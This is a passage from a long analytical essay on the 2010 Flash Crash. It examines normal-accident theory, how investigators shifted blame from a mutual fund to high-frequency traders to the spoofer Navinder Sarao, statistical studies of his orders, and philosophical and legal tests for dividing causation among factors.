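Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, though his part in the 6 May crash is still contested. Even if he contributed to it, the crash may still have been a normal accident. For Palmer and Maher, one trader's misconduct could be the small failure that the system magnified. Perrow's objection to the 2008 case rests on what people knew and how much their behavior explains. A spoofer intends to mislead other traders, but he may not know that he is risking a crash, and he does not control how the market works. The financial elites Perrow describes had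 changed the institutions themselves. If Cliff and Northrop are right that exchange officials or regulators ignored clear warnings, Perrow's reasoning would apply more directly to them.

If a saboteur had stopped the pumps at Three Mile Island, nobody would call the event a pure accident. But the stuck valve, the misleading light and the operators' training would still be needed to explain why a stopped pump led to a meltdown. Similarly, if someone manipulated the market on 6 May, the crash would not be a pure normal accident, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong, but the interactions would still be relevant.

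### Whether any disaster would fit

Perrow's theory holds that accidents in certain systems are inevitable, but it does not predict how often they will happen. A single crash therefore seems to confirm the theory, even though ten years without one would not count against it. High-reliability theory is similarly hard to disprove, because its supporters can respond to any accident by saying that the organization was not reliable enough. Cliff and Northrop acknowledge that critics accuse the whole study of technological failure of relying on hindsight.

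Even past cases are hard to classify. Cliff and Northrop write that the loss of Challenger was a normal accident in Perrow's terms, but the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* excludes it. Supporters of the theory also disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable. Clearfield later wrote *Meltdown* with András Tilcsik, about disasters with the features Perrow identified. According to strategy+business' *How to become a master of disaster*, they consider those disasters preventable.

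Min and Borch support their reading with the small daily crashes in Johnson and colleagues' data. This evidence adds little support, because an accident need not be frequent to be normal in Perrow's sense. Golub and colleagues, whom Min and Borch also cite, traced most such events to single sweep orders, which makes them closer to component failures than to system accidents.

The theory is easier to test by asking what would make crashes rarer. It implies that more slack should help, as patient lenders did in Paulin and colleagues' simulated markets. Comparing real markets with different safeguards would provide stronger evidence. For the 6 May crash, the test would be whether a single repair, such as a price limit in the sell algorithm, would have prevented it. If so, a faulty component would explain the crash at least as well as Perrow's theory does, even though the repaired market might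 still be open to a different crash later.

### Links that carry buyers as well as trouble

Gharib links the trading venues' uncoordinated halts to the "loosely-coupled nature of the market". If the market was loosely coupled, it lacked one of Perrow's two conditions for a normal accident. Gharib says the NYSE did not use its safeguard, while Min and Borch say it did, but either way, orders could go to other venues.

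The trading was tightly coupled even though the safeguards were barely connected. The uncoordinated halts did not amount to loose coupling in Perrow's sense, because they gave nobody more spare time or capacity.

According to Cliff and Northrop, some exchanges deliberately cut a connection that afternoon by declaring "self-help", a regulatory option that lets an exchange disregard another's prices when they appear faulty. This protects the exchange against bad data, but it also separates its sellers from buyers on the other exchange. The breakdown in arbitrage that Menkveld and Yueshen describe would have had a similar effect.

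Reducing coupling is therefore ambiguous advice for a market, because the connection that spreads selling from Chicago to New York also brings New York's buyers to Chicago. After the crash, regulators introduced a common pause for shares, which makes every venue stop trading a share at the same time. Nautilus presents such pauses as a way to reduce tight coupling, and they do slow trading down, but they also tie the venues' safeguards more closely to one another.

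### Where the event begins and ends

Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, questions the assumption, shared by every explanation so far, that there was one event to explain. He uses *eventalization* to mean marking off some happenings in time and space and presenting them as a single, significant event. The *Wall Street Journal* used "Flash Crash" in a headline at 4:15 p.m. that day, and within an hour the paper's market blog noted that the term had caught on. The blog also remarked that the name recalled "flash trading", a controversial form of electronic trading, so the name already suggested a possible cause.

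Borch shows that accounts of the crash differ depending on where writers draw its boundaries. The physicist Didier Sornette and his co-author Susanne von der Becke describe only the fall in prices and use it to show that fast programs can follow one another into a crash. Donald MacKenzie includes the spread to New York and sees a crisis of tightly connected markets. A high-frequency trader Borch interviewed preferred to stress the "Flash Recovery", to which fast programs might have contributed. The table applies Borch's argument to the evidence about 6 May.

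| What counts as the event | Explanation that stands out |
|---|---|
| The E-mini from 2:32 to the halt | The fund's order and the volume loop |
| The E-mini from 2:41 to the halt | Selling by fast traders |
| Shares and exchange-traded funds from 2:40 to 3:00 | Pauses, late data and stub quotes |
| The fall and the recovery together | The departure and return of buyers |
| Thousands of small crashes over several years | Market rules, thin order books or crowds of similar programs |

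Borch also thinks the crash became famous because it matched old fears of machines running out of control and of crowds sweeping people along. The crowd story fits only some of the evidence, because many programs withdrew from the market instead of joining the selling, and writers who describe a stampede of algorithms often leave this out.

The boundaries also affect how serious the accident appears. Borch cites a survey of 380 financial advisers, most of whom reported that the disruption had hardly affected them. None of the roughly 30 market participants he interviewed described the crash as a catastrophe, though people who work in algorithmic trading have reasons to play it down. Cliff and Northrop extend the event to include what might have happened. They argue that if the fall had come just before the market closed at 4 p.m., traders in Tokyo would have seen New York's largest one-day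 drop, with no recovery and no explanation, and would have sold.

Borch's argument still allows that some boundaries are better than others. An account that stops at 2:45:28 cannot explain why prices recovered while the fund was selling faster than before, and one that covers only the E-mini cannot explain why some shares traded at one cent after the E-mini had begun to rise. But the choice of boundary limits who can be suspected. Anyone who looks only at the E-mini's fall will blame people who traded E-minis that afternoon, and will miss the NYSE's late data and the firms that stopped bidding for shares.

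## How blame moved from a fund to fast traders to a spoofer

Between May 2010 and April 2015, the main suspect changed from an unknown trader thought to have mistyped an order to a mutual-fund group, then to high-frequency traders, and finally to a man who traded from his home in London. The market records of 6 May stayed the same, but investigators examined different parts of them and asked different questions.

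### A typing error, then a fund

In the first days after the crash, many people assumed that somebody had mistyped an order, but the idea faded when investigators found no sign of such an error. According to Euromoney's *FX news*, the CME announced that it had found no illegal or improper activity in its own market on 6 May.

On 15 May, Reuters named Waddell & Reed as the large seller that traders had been speculating about. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, about 250 firms had traded E-minis between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., and the CFTC and SEC looked hardest at the ten largest holders on each side. Their preliminary report of 18 May described an unnamed firm that had sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51 and accounted for about 9 percent of the hour's trading. But the agencies accepted that the firm was hedging, an ordinary and lawful reason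 to sell.

The fund replied that its managers had feared the European debt crisis would reach the United States and wanted to reduce their exposure to shares quickly. It said its sales made up 1 percent of the day's volume and the market normally absorbs such trades easily, and pointed out that the E-mini had rallied during its sale. It added that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened for less than a second.

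These statements don't clear the fund, even if they are accurate. The 1 percent and the 9 percent describe the same sales, first as a share of the whole day's trading and then as a share of a single hour's. CME Group's defense of the sale relied on the same points about volume and the rally, and it has the same weaknesses. A narrow gap between buying and selling prices is weak evidence of a healthy market, because the gap can be narrow even when few orders are waiting. If one buyer wants a single contract at 1,100.00 and one seller offers a single contract at 1,100.25, the gap is as small as it can be, but an order to sell ten contracts would push the price down at once.

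The market can absorb such a trade more easily if it is made slowly. According to FOW's summary of the official report, the fund had made a trade at least as large within the previous year, partly by hand, over five hours. For 75,000 contracts, that would be 250 a minute, compared with the nearly 4,000 a minute the fund sold on 6 May.

### Fast traders join the list

Many people suspected high-frequency traders before anyone had published evidence about them. In a survey in late June 2010, more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to the volatility on May 6.

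The official report of 30 September described a chain of events that included both the fund and the fast traders. According to FOW's summary, the chain began as worried investors held back and the value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini fell from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion by early afternoon. The fund then started selling, and the high-frequency traders who had bought some of its contracts resold many of them as prices fell.

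Readers blamed different links in the chain of events. A columnist in WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the sell algorithm "the face of evil behind the crash". Critics of fast trading pointed instead to the quick reselling of contracts. The regulators did not accuse the fast traders of misconduct and described this reselling as the firms' typical practice.

According to the report's figures, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45. The fund sold 35,000 of these, and other institutions, which hardly anyone blamed, sold the remaining 45,000. The fund stood out because it was by far the largest single seller and its program had no price limit.

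### Three versions of one study

Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early analysis informed the official report, described the fast traders' role differently each time they revised their study.

| Version | Conclusion about high-frequency traders |
|---|---|
| 2011 | They "did not trigger" the crash, but their response to the selling made prices more volatile |
| 2014 | They "did not cause" the crash, but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower firms |
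| 2017 | Their trading pattern "did not change" when prices fell |

The three conclusions are compatible, although each seems to blame the fast traders less than the one before. The fast traders could have worsened the crash through their usual practice of taking the last few contracts at each price. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that volatility strengthens this effect, because orders at the best price run out sooner and the fast traders then act sooner still.

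In 2014 the researchers concluded that exchanges should encourage fast firms to wait for other traders' orders instead of rushing to trade first, and they recommended short pauses like the CME's. By 2017 they asked mainly whether intermediaries had behaved differently during the crash, a narrower question that their data could answer better. Their finding that this behavior "did not change" does not show that it did no harm.

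In 2014, the researchers wrote that the CFTC had cut off academic access to the relevant data after they published their first results. Without the data, they could not directly estimate how much the fast firms' habits cost market makers. That estimate might have shown whether those habits had made the market more fragile. Two of the four researchers had been full-time CFTC employees, and the others had worked for the agency as contractors. Senior CFTC staff, including the enforcement division, had reviewed their early results before the official report came out.

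### A trader in London

By 2015 many people in finance thought the question of blame was settled. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) expresses the surprise when the authorities accused someone else: "It was Waddell & Reed. Right?" An FBI agent swore out a secret criminal complaint against Navinder Singh Sarao in February, and the CFTC sued him on 17 April. JD Supra (2015) reports that the CFTC's case became public on 21 April, the day of his arrest.

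Sarao owned Nav Sarao Futures Limited, was its only employee, and traded from his home. The authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), he wrote to his broker in June 2009 that he needed a technician to add "a cancel if close function" to his trading software. By November he had a program that placed sell orders three, four, five and six price levels above the best offer.

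The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how the program worked. Just after noon on 4 May 2010, when the lowest offer for E-mini contracts was 1,172.50, Sarao placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00. Everyone could see the orders because they were close to the market price. But a buyer would have had to use up every cheaper offer before reaching them, and the program moved them up or down with the market. In twelve minutes it changed each order 152 times, and then Sarao cancelled all four without selling a contract. The technique is called layering because the orders sit in layers above the market price.

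Sarao meant the orders to look like a large supply of contracts and so discourage buyers. While the program was on, he typically sold other contracts with ordinary orders and bought them back at a slightly lower price. After he turned it off, he bought as the price recovered and then sold. On 4 May he bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823, or about $13.50 per contract, just over one tick.

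He also placed orders by hand for 188 or 289 contracts, while other traders' orders averaged seven. He typically placed these orders two or three ticks above the best offer and usually cancelled them within two seconds. The CFTC called this "flash spoofing" and said it strengthened the effect of the layers.

The CME had noticed Sarao before the crash. On 23 March 2010, it told his broker that it had sent him 1,613 error messages in five minutes about orders that were no longer in the book. Sarao apologized and said he had only been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did almost 24 hours a day. Another CME letter, dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, reminded him to enter orders in good faith. It concerned orders he had placed before the market opened on days in 2008 and 2009, not that day's trading. Later that month he told his broker that he had phoned the exchange "and told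 em to kiss my ass".

### His orders on the day of the crash

The two complaints give times in Central time. In Eastern time, Sarao's day went like this:

- **10:20 a.m.** He turns the program on for six minutes, with four sell orders totalling 2,100 contracts. The E-mini falls by 0.39 percent in that time.
- **12:17 p.m.** He turns it on again, with five orders for 600 contracts each.
- **1:33.** He starts to flash orders by hand. By 2:45 he has placed 135 of them, for 32,046 contracts in all, and cancelled 132 before they traded.
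- **2:13.** He adds a sixth layer, which brings the total to 3,600 contracts, worth roughly $200 million.
- **2:40:12.** He turns the program off. Its orders are by then almost equal to all the visible buy orders in the market.
- **From about 2:41.** The steep fall begins. The CME's halt comes at 2:45:28.

From 12:17 to 2:40 his layers made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the visible book. The program replaced or changed them more than 19,000 times. Prosecutors counted more than 20 million contracts in his order changes over the whole day, and fewer than 19 million in everyone else's combined. Moving a 600-contract order by one tick adds 600 to that count, so the figure measures how active the program was, not how much he wanted to sell.

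The timing fits poorly with the government's case. Sarao's program had been off for more than five minutes when the price reached its low. Both agencies pointed to a 3.61 percent fall in the E-mini during the long cycle, but that fall ended at 2:40, before the crash itself. They also said the price typically rebounded when Sarao switched the program off, but this time it went into its steepest drop.

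His behavior on 6 May was also not very different from that of other days. The table combines figures from the two complaints.

| Day in 2010 | Minutes with the program on | Sarao's net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | 212 | $821,389 |
| 4 May | 200 | $876,823 |
| 5 May | 254 | $435,185 |
| 6 May | more than 265 | $879,018 |

Navinder Sarao earned only about $2,200 more on 6 May, the day of the crash, than he had two days before. That day was unusual because a single cycle of his spoofing program lasted 143 minutes, when his cycles normally lasted less than six. But the CFTC counted at least 442 trading days on which he used the program, and a flash crash occurred on only one of them.

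### From "contributed" to "caused"

The CFTC's complaint connects Sarao, in several cautious steps, to the slower decline before the crash. According to the complaint, his actions "contributed to" an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which "contributed to market conditions" that caused this 3.61 percent decline. The agency's press release, CFTC (2015), instead says the same conditions "led to the Flash Crash".

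Other writers shortened the causal chain further. In Nautilus' *Why the Cause of the 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015), Clearfield and Weatherall write that, according to the complaint, Sarao's activity "directly contributed" to the crash. The complaint uses those words for a loss of liquidity, "in conjunction with other market events". The passage summarizes the 2010 preliminary findings, which did not mention Sarao. A Bloomberg column headlined *Guy Trading at Home Caused the Flash Crash* (2015) opened with mock celebration that the authorities had caught him.

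The government could win its case without proving that Sarao caused the crash. To prove manipulation, the CFTC had to show that he meant to create artificial prices and did so, on 6 May or any other day it listed. An artificial move of one tick could be enough.

### Whether distant orders move the price

The most detailed challenge to the government's account came in January 2016 from the economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor and former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, and the astronomer Gregory Laughlin. In a draft paper, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, they analyzed every change in the ten visible price levels on each side of the E-mini order book, timestamped to the millisecond. Most earlier academic studies had used completed trades, which leave out canceled orders.

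They confirmed that the order book was lopsided in the hour before the crash. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, but only at deeper price levels, and the first four levels looked fairly balanced. This fits Sarao's program, which typically placed orders at levels four to seven. Several days in late April and early May showed a similar excess of sell orders, but none of them ended in a crash.

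Aldrich and colleagues then tested whether such an excess predicts falling prices. They took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and fitted the equation

*r*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*d*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

Here *r*ₜ is the percentage change in price over five seconds, *d*ₜ₋₁ is the number of contracts for sale minus the number buyers wanted in the previous five seconds, and εₜ covers everything else. If extra sell orders push the price down, β₁ is negative.

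For levels four to seven, β₁ was negative but minute. An extra 2,400 sell orders, the size of Sarao's typical strategy, was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the next five seconds, which is less than a hundredth of one tick. The estimate was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May. The researchers point out that it could look significant simply because Sarao was active on a day when something else pushed prices down. A model in which prices, trades and orders all influence one another gave an even smaller effect over two minutes.

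They compare the 0.0135 basis points with a crash of about 500 basis points, which makes the effect look even smaller than it may have been. The first figure covers five seconds and the second several minutes, while Sarao's orders stayed in the book for over two hours. If the effect had repeated every five seconds throughout the long cycle and had grown in proportion to his 3,000 to 3,600 contracts, it would have added up to about 30 basis points, or 0.3 percent. That is still less than a tenth of the fall in the same period, which came before the crash.

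The researchers simulated a market to support their view that the fund's sale and an unsettled market were enough to explain the crash. The simulation had two fast traders and a third agent representing everyone else. When the price dropped by at least two ticks over two periods, a fast trader sold to every buyer at the best price and posted new orders one tick lower. The third agent traded and posted orders at random. When it accounted for 70 percent of the activity, 11 percent of runs crashed. Tilting its orders toward selling, to imitate the fund, raised the share of runs that crashed to 22 percent. When it accounted for 50 percent of the activity, the same tilt raised that share from 53 to 68 percent.

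The simulation shows that steady selling can make a crash more likely, but it provides little evidence about spoofing. Its fast traders react only to price changes and ignore waiting orders, so fake orders could not deceive them. The evidence about Sarao therefore comes from the order-book data. The researchers admit that they cannot rule out the possibility that some programs looked for signs of selling deep in the order book and left the market because of them.

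### The best case for the prosecution

The government's case is most plausible in that gap. *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, by Lofchie, describes the declaration of the CFTC's expert, Berkeley finance professor Terrence Hendershott. Analysts working with the Department of Justice found that, on sample days in April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 3,000 contracts when the program was on, compared with an average imbalance of about 500 when it was off. An expert also found that prices usually fell while the program ran and rebounded afterwards. The rebounds are hard to explain if Sarao was choosing moments when the price was about to fall anyway.

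Sarao's profits also suggest that his fake orders moved prices more than Aldrich and colleagues estimated. He made about $40 million from E-minis between 2010 and 2014, often at around a tick or less per contract. If the fake orders earned even a small part of that, the estimate is much too low. Some of the money may have come from ordinary skill, since he wrote in 2012 that he had made most of his fortune on no more than 20 very volatile days.

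The statistical test could also have missed part of what Sarao did. It averages over all orders at the deeper levels on 34 days, and most of those orders were probably genuine. An effect that is tiny on average could be much larger when buyers are already nervous and few orders are waiting. The test's observations are five seconds apart, which makes them poorly suited to detecting flash orders that lasted two seconds or less. Sarao was still placing flash orders by hand during the steep fall, closer to the market price than his layers.

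The prosecution's strongest argument would therefore be about the hours before the crash. The spoofer had more than $170 million of fake sell orders in the market from 12:17, and real buyers were withdrawing during the early afternoon. If some of them left because of his orders, the fund found fewer buyers at 2:32 than it otherwise would have. But the news from Greece would have produced the same withdrawal, and no published study has separated the two effects. A price effect of about one tick is also far smaller than the E-mini's fall of more than 200 ticks.

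No court weighed these arguments at trial. Sarao fought extradition and lost, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. CFTC (2016) announced its own settlement the following week, and the CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) required him to pay more than $38 million. According to Hedgeweek, the consent order found that his program had changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May and that only 81 contracts had traded. In January 2020, a federal judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail and a year of home confinement.

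The settlement repeated the claim that Sarao had contributed to the imbalance. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* criticized the agency for this, arguing that conduct he had repeated thousands of times was a habit and not the cause of one crash. That argument goes too far, because a habit can do unusual damage on an unusual day, as the fast traders' habits may have done. But Sarao's plea, in which he admitted deceiving other traders, does not show whether the market would have crashed without him.

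### Why the blame moved

Each group of investigators could see some suspects better than others.

| Who investigated | What they could see | Who stood out |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC and SEC staff, May 2010 | The largest E-mini traders and their positions | A fund that only sold |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Completed trades, sorted by type of account | Fast traders as a group |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The fund's own trading records | The fund, partly as a victim |
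| CFTC and Department of Justice, 2015 | One trader's orders, cancellations and emails | Sarao |
| Aldrich and colleagues | All visible orders, without names | The fund, with late price data as a possible factor |

Sarao would have been hard to find in the trade data. On 4 May he was the fifth-largest trader in the E-mini, but his position swung from more than 2,000 contracts long to more than 1,500 short within 40 minutes. That swing was probably too large for him to count as an intermediary under Kirilenko's definition, so his account was most likely classed with the opportunistic traders. His layered orders left almost no trace in the trade data because almost none of them were executed.

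James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, oversaw the agency's work on the official report. He told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the entire order book from the CME but did not look for spoofing because they were not thinking about it. Missing data therefore cannot explain the five-year delay. The official report did include a promise to look into abusive practices, but only those that slow down trading systems. The difference seems to have been made by an outsider, a trader who had studied the order book, noticed the pattern of large, vanishing sell orders, and took it to the CFTC as a whistleblower.

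The law also made some suspects easier to pursue than others. Selling 75,000 contracts quickly is legal, and so is reselling a contract within seconds. Regulators can respond to a feedback loop of such trades with new rules, such as the price bands for shares, but a prosecution requires illegal conduct, such as deception. Congress did not ban spoofing by name until the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, after the crash. For earlier conduct, as the law firm Milbank explains, the authorities relied on general bans on manipulation and deceit. The criminal complaint therefore charges Sarao with fraud and manipulation on 6 May 2010, while its spoofing charge concerns a day in March 2014. Dodd-Frank also lets the CFTC pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties, which gives people a reason to report conduct that the agency can punish.

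A named person also makes a better story than a market. Sarao, a London trader with a custom-built program, had set up a company called Nav Sarao Milking Markets Limited shortly before the crash. He was again the center of attention when Aldrich and colleagues published their draft. UC Santa Cruz (2016) noted that their doubts about his role in causing the crash had drawn the most interest, and Gandel (2016) titled an article *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn't Cause the Flash Crash*. WatersTechnology's writer was relieved to believe that a small-time trader could not bring down the Dow.

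The same draft includes an unnamed possible culprit. Almost a fifth of the day's trading in SPY, the large index fund, took place off the exchanges, and firms reported those trades separately to the public price feed. From 2:42:45, some of these reports arrived late, so the feed jumped between current prices and old, higher ones. The rules allowed a delay of 90 seconds. When the delay reached that limit at 2:46:18, the late reports began to carry an out-of-sequence label, but prices were already recovering.

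Aldrich and colleagues found 878 quarter-seconds on 6 May in which SPY's reported prices differed by more than 50 cents, and never more than one on any other day they checked. A trading program that received two prices for the same fund might well have stopped buying, as firms did when their other data checks failed. But the reports may have fallen behind simply because trading was so fast, and the steep fall in prices had begun before the first late report appeared. The researchers call their explanation preliminary. They could not identify the firms that sent the late reports and found no sign that those firms had broken a rule.

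## Testing who caused the crash and who was at fault

Whether someone helped to cause a crash depends on what would have happened otherwise, while fault depends on what they intended, knew or should have known, and on what they owed to other people. Someone can therefore help to cause a crash without doing anything wrong, or break the law without causing one. People who argued about 6 May often confused cause with fault. Some who thought the fund had started the crash treated its use of the program as immoral, and some took Sarao's dishonesty as evidence that he had moved the whole market.

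Sarao's guilty plea made only a narrow admission about cause. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he accepted that his fake orders led others to trade at prices, quantities or times that they would not have chosen "but for" those orders. This admission covers thousands of trades over five years, most of them a tick or so away from where they would otherwise have been, but it leaves open whether the E-mini would have dropped 5 percent without him.

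### Tests for a cause

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well when one thing goes wrong but gives strange results when there are more causes than the outcome needs.

In the market of five trading firms, each firm bid for 200 contracts and stopped bidding once the price had fallen too far. Selling 1,799 contracts left three firms in the market, while selling 1,800 emptied the order book. If three investors are the only sellers and each sells 900 contracts at the same moment, they sell 2,700 in total and the market collapses. If any one of them had not sold, the other two would still have sold 1,800, which is enough to empty the book. By the but-for test, none of the three caused the collapse, even though they were the only sellers.

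In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that what we ordinarily call a cause is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, or an INUS condition. His example is a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit would not have started a fire without flammable material nearby, and a sprinkler would have put the fire out. The short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to burn the house down, but the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. The house could also have burned down another way, such as if someone had knocked over an oil stove.

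The fund's sale could be a cause of the crash in this sense, even though it was not enough by itself and markets can crash without a mutual fund selling.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright developed a related test for courts, the NESS test, short for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Under this test, a factor is a cause if some set of conditions that were actually present was enough for the outcome with that factor but not without it. In the example, the sales by the first two investors and the five firms' limits form a sufficient set. Without the first investor, the set is no longer sufficient, so that investor is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two investors.

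However, the NESS test classes very many people as causes. If 1,800 contracts are enough to empty the order book and 1,900 people each sell one, all 1,900 are causes, because each belongs to many groups of 1,800 whose sales would have been just enough. For 6 May, the causes would probably include a large share of those who sold E-minis during the fall, along with every firm that stopped bidding. Using the test properly also requires knowing which sets of conditions were sufficient, and nobody knows that for the Flash Crash.

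### The suspects on 6 May and on other days

A rougher method is to ask whether the market would have crashed without a given factor, and whether that factor was also present on days when the market did not crash. A factor that was present on many calm days cannot be enough on its own to cause a crash. It may still have been necessary, as oxygen is for a fire, but its presence on calm days is a reason to look for what was different on 6 May.

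| Suspect | Would the market have crashed without it? | Was it present on days without a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's sale | Probably not at that time or to that depth | Yes for the size, apparently not for the speed |
| High-frequency traders | Unknown | Yes, trading in much the same way |
| Sarao's spoofing | Probably | Yes, on hundreds of days |
| Late data | Probably for futures, perhaps not for some shares | Not on this scale, on the days researchers checked |
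| A thin order book | Probably not | Yes, in milder forms |

The best comparison is an earlier sale by the same fund. According to the official report, only two other single-day sales in the previous twelve months had been as large or larger, and the fund had made one of them. It sold that time through a combination of manual trading and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, and the market did not crash.

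The size of the sale also answers a point that Nautilus attributes to the CME's side, that firms like the fund may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year. Those trades may be similar in kind, but the official report, in a passage that Kirilenko and colleagues reprint, describes this sale as the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of 2010.

The sale on 6 May was faster, but the market was also more nervous that day, and its order book was thinning before the fund began to sell. Comparing the two days therefore cannot separate the effect of a fast sale from the effect of a weak market. That would require an equally fast sale on a calm day, and there does not seem to be one on record.

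A second piece of evidence is that the fund's sales were about as large as the whole gap between long-term sellers and buyers during the fall. Subtracting the fund's sales leaves almost nothing for the intermediaries to absorb. But some of the long-term buyers came in because the price had dropped, and some of the other sellers sold for the same reason.

"Without the fund's sale" is also ambiguous, because the fund could have sold nothing or sold more slowly. It started at 2:32 and, Nautilus reports, wanted to finish before the market closed at 4 p.m., so it could not have taken five hours, as it had for an earlier sale. Selling 75,000 contracts evenly over those 88 minutes would have meant about 850 a minute, or about 11,500 by the time of the CME's halt instead of 35,000. That is still nearly twice the most that the intermediaries ever held in total, so a bad fall would have been possible,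 though much less likely. The slower sale is the more useful comparison for judging fault, since hardly anyone thinks the fund was obliged not to hedge.

It is harder to say what the afternoon would have been like without high-frequency traders, who took part in almost a third of the trading. If they had stopped trading that morning, their buy orders would have disappeared along with their sell orders, and slower firms might or might not have replaced them. If they had only held on to the 2,000 contracts that they sold aggressively just before the halt, there would have been less selling when buyers were scarcest. Removing the traders entirely could have had the opposite result from removing only those sales.

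Sarao's spoofing is the weakest explanation for the crash when 6 May is compared with other days. The CFTC gave twelve days as examples of his effect on prices, including 10 May, the Monday after the crash. At times on those days, his orders made up as much as 40 percent of all sell orders, compared with 20 to 29 percent during the long cycle on 6 May.

The price did not always fall when Sarao used the program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) describes several cycles. On 27 April 2010, the E-mini dropped by about 0.7 percent in under seven minutes while his orders were in the book, but Standard & Poor's also cut Greece's credit rating to junk that day. On 10 March 2014, he kept five large sell orders in the book for 86 minutes, and the price ended about six ticks higher than the best offer at the start. farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of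 Illinois, calculated from his profits that his strategy moved prices by an average of about one tick on most days.

FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes Aldrich and colleagues, who concluded from their own data that it is "highly unlikely" Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. The evidence supports "unlikely" at most, because when a market is near a threshold, a small effect can determine whether it crashes, as it did in the market of five firms. If Sarao's orders drove away a few nervous buyers and their absence set off the crash, he was a but-for cause, even if his orders usually had little effect.

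Aldrich's group found no price mismatch comparable to 6 May's on any other day they checked, so late data sets that day apart more clearly than any other suspected cause. But the delays may have been a result of the crash, since they began only after futures had started their steep fall. They could still have been a but-for cause of something smaller, such as one company's shares trading at a cent after the last serious bidder had left.

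The thin order book easily passes the but-for test. At the halt, buy orders were down to under 1 percent of their level at the start of the day, so the morning's book held roughly 100,000 contracts or more. A book that stayed that deep could have absorbed the fund's entire order. But a crash is largely the disappearance of buyers, so blaming it on a lack of buyers comes close to restating that it happened. It is more informative to ask why the book was already thin at 2:32, before the fund had sold anything. The candidates are the news from Europe, cautious firms and possibly Sarao.

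### What the records cannot settle

WatersTechnology reports that causation is hard to establish here partly because nobody can fully reconstruct what happened in the market. Even a perfect record would not be enough, because it would show what traders did at the prices that occurred but not what they would have done at other prices. A firm that stopped bidding at 2:44 might have stayed until 3:30 if the price had fallen half as fast. That would have depended on its code and its staff's judgment, both of which have since changed.

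The answer also depends on what counts as the same crash. The market was nervous that afternoon, and another large seller might have arrived at 3:15 and found just as few buyers. This is plausible because other long-term investors sold about 45,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. In that case, the fund determined when the market crashed, but not whether it did. The "probably" entries in the table are judgments about that afternoon's prices, and would be weaker as claims about the whole day.

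### Dividing a crash among its causes

When causes work together, one might still want to know how much each contributed. An invented example shows why this is awkward. Let F be the fund's sale, H the fast traders' reselling and T a thin order book, and suppose the market falls by these amounts:

| Factors present | Fall in percent |
|---|---|
| F alone | 1 |
| H alone | 0 |
| T alone | 1 |
| F and H | 2 |
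| F and T | 3 |
| H and T | 1 |
| F, H and T | 9 |

Removing the fund from the full combination reduces the fall from 9 percent to 1 percent, a reduction of 8 points. Removing the fast traders reduces the fall by 6 points, and removing the thin book reduces it by 7. These reductions add up to 21 points, more than the 9-point fall itself, because each one includes the effect of the same interaction.

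The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for sharing out what a group earns when its members achieve more together than apart. It can also divide a loss. One imagines the factors arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds to the fall when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is the fall when only the factors in *S* are present, factor *i* adds

*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

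when it arrives after the factors in *S*. With three factors there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | F adds | H adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, H, T | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| F, T, H | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| H, F, T | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| H, T, F | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| T, F, H | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| T, H, F | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.67** | **2.17** | **3.17** |

The averages add up to 9, apart from rounding. The fund gets the largest share because it adds 8 points whenever it arrives last. The fast traders get over 2 points even though they add nothing on their own.

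These shares divide the effect and do not measure guilt. The fund's share would be 3.67 whether it sold from prudence, by accident or to ruin a rival. The thin book has a share of 3.17, although a market condition cannot be guilty. A spoofer added to the example would have a share of zero if he made no difference in any combination, even if he were the only criminal.

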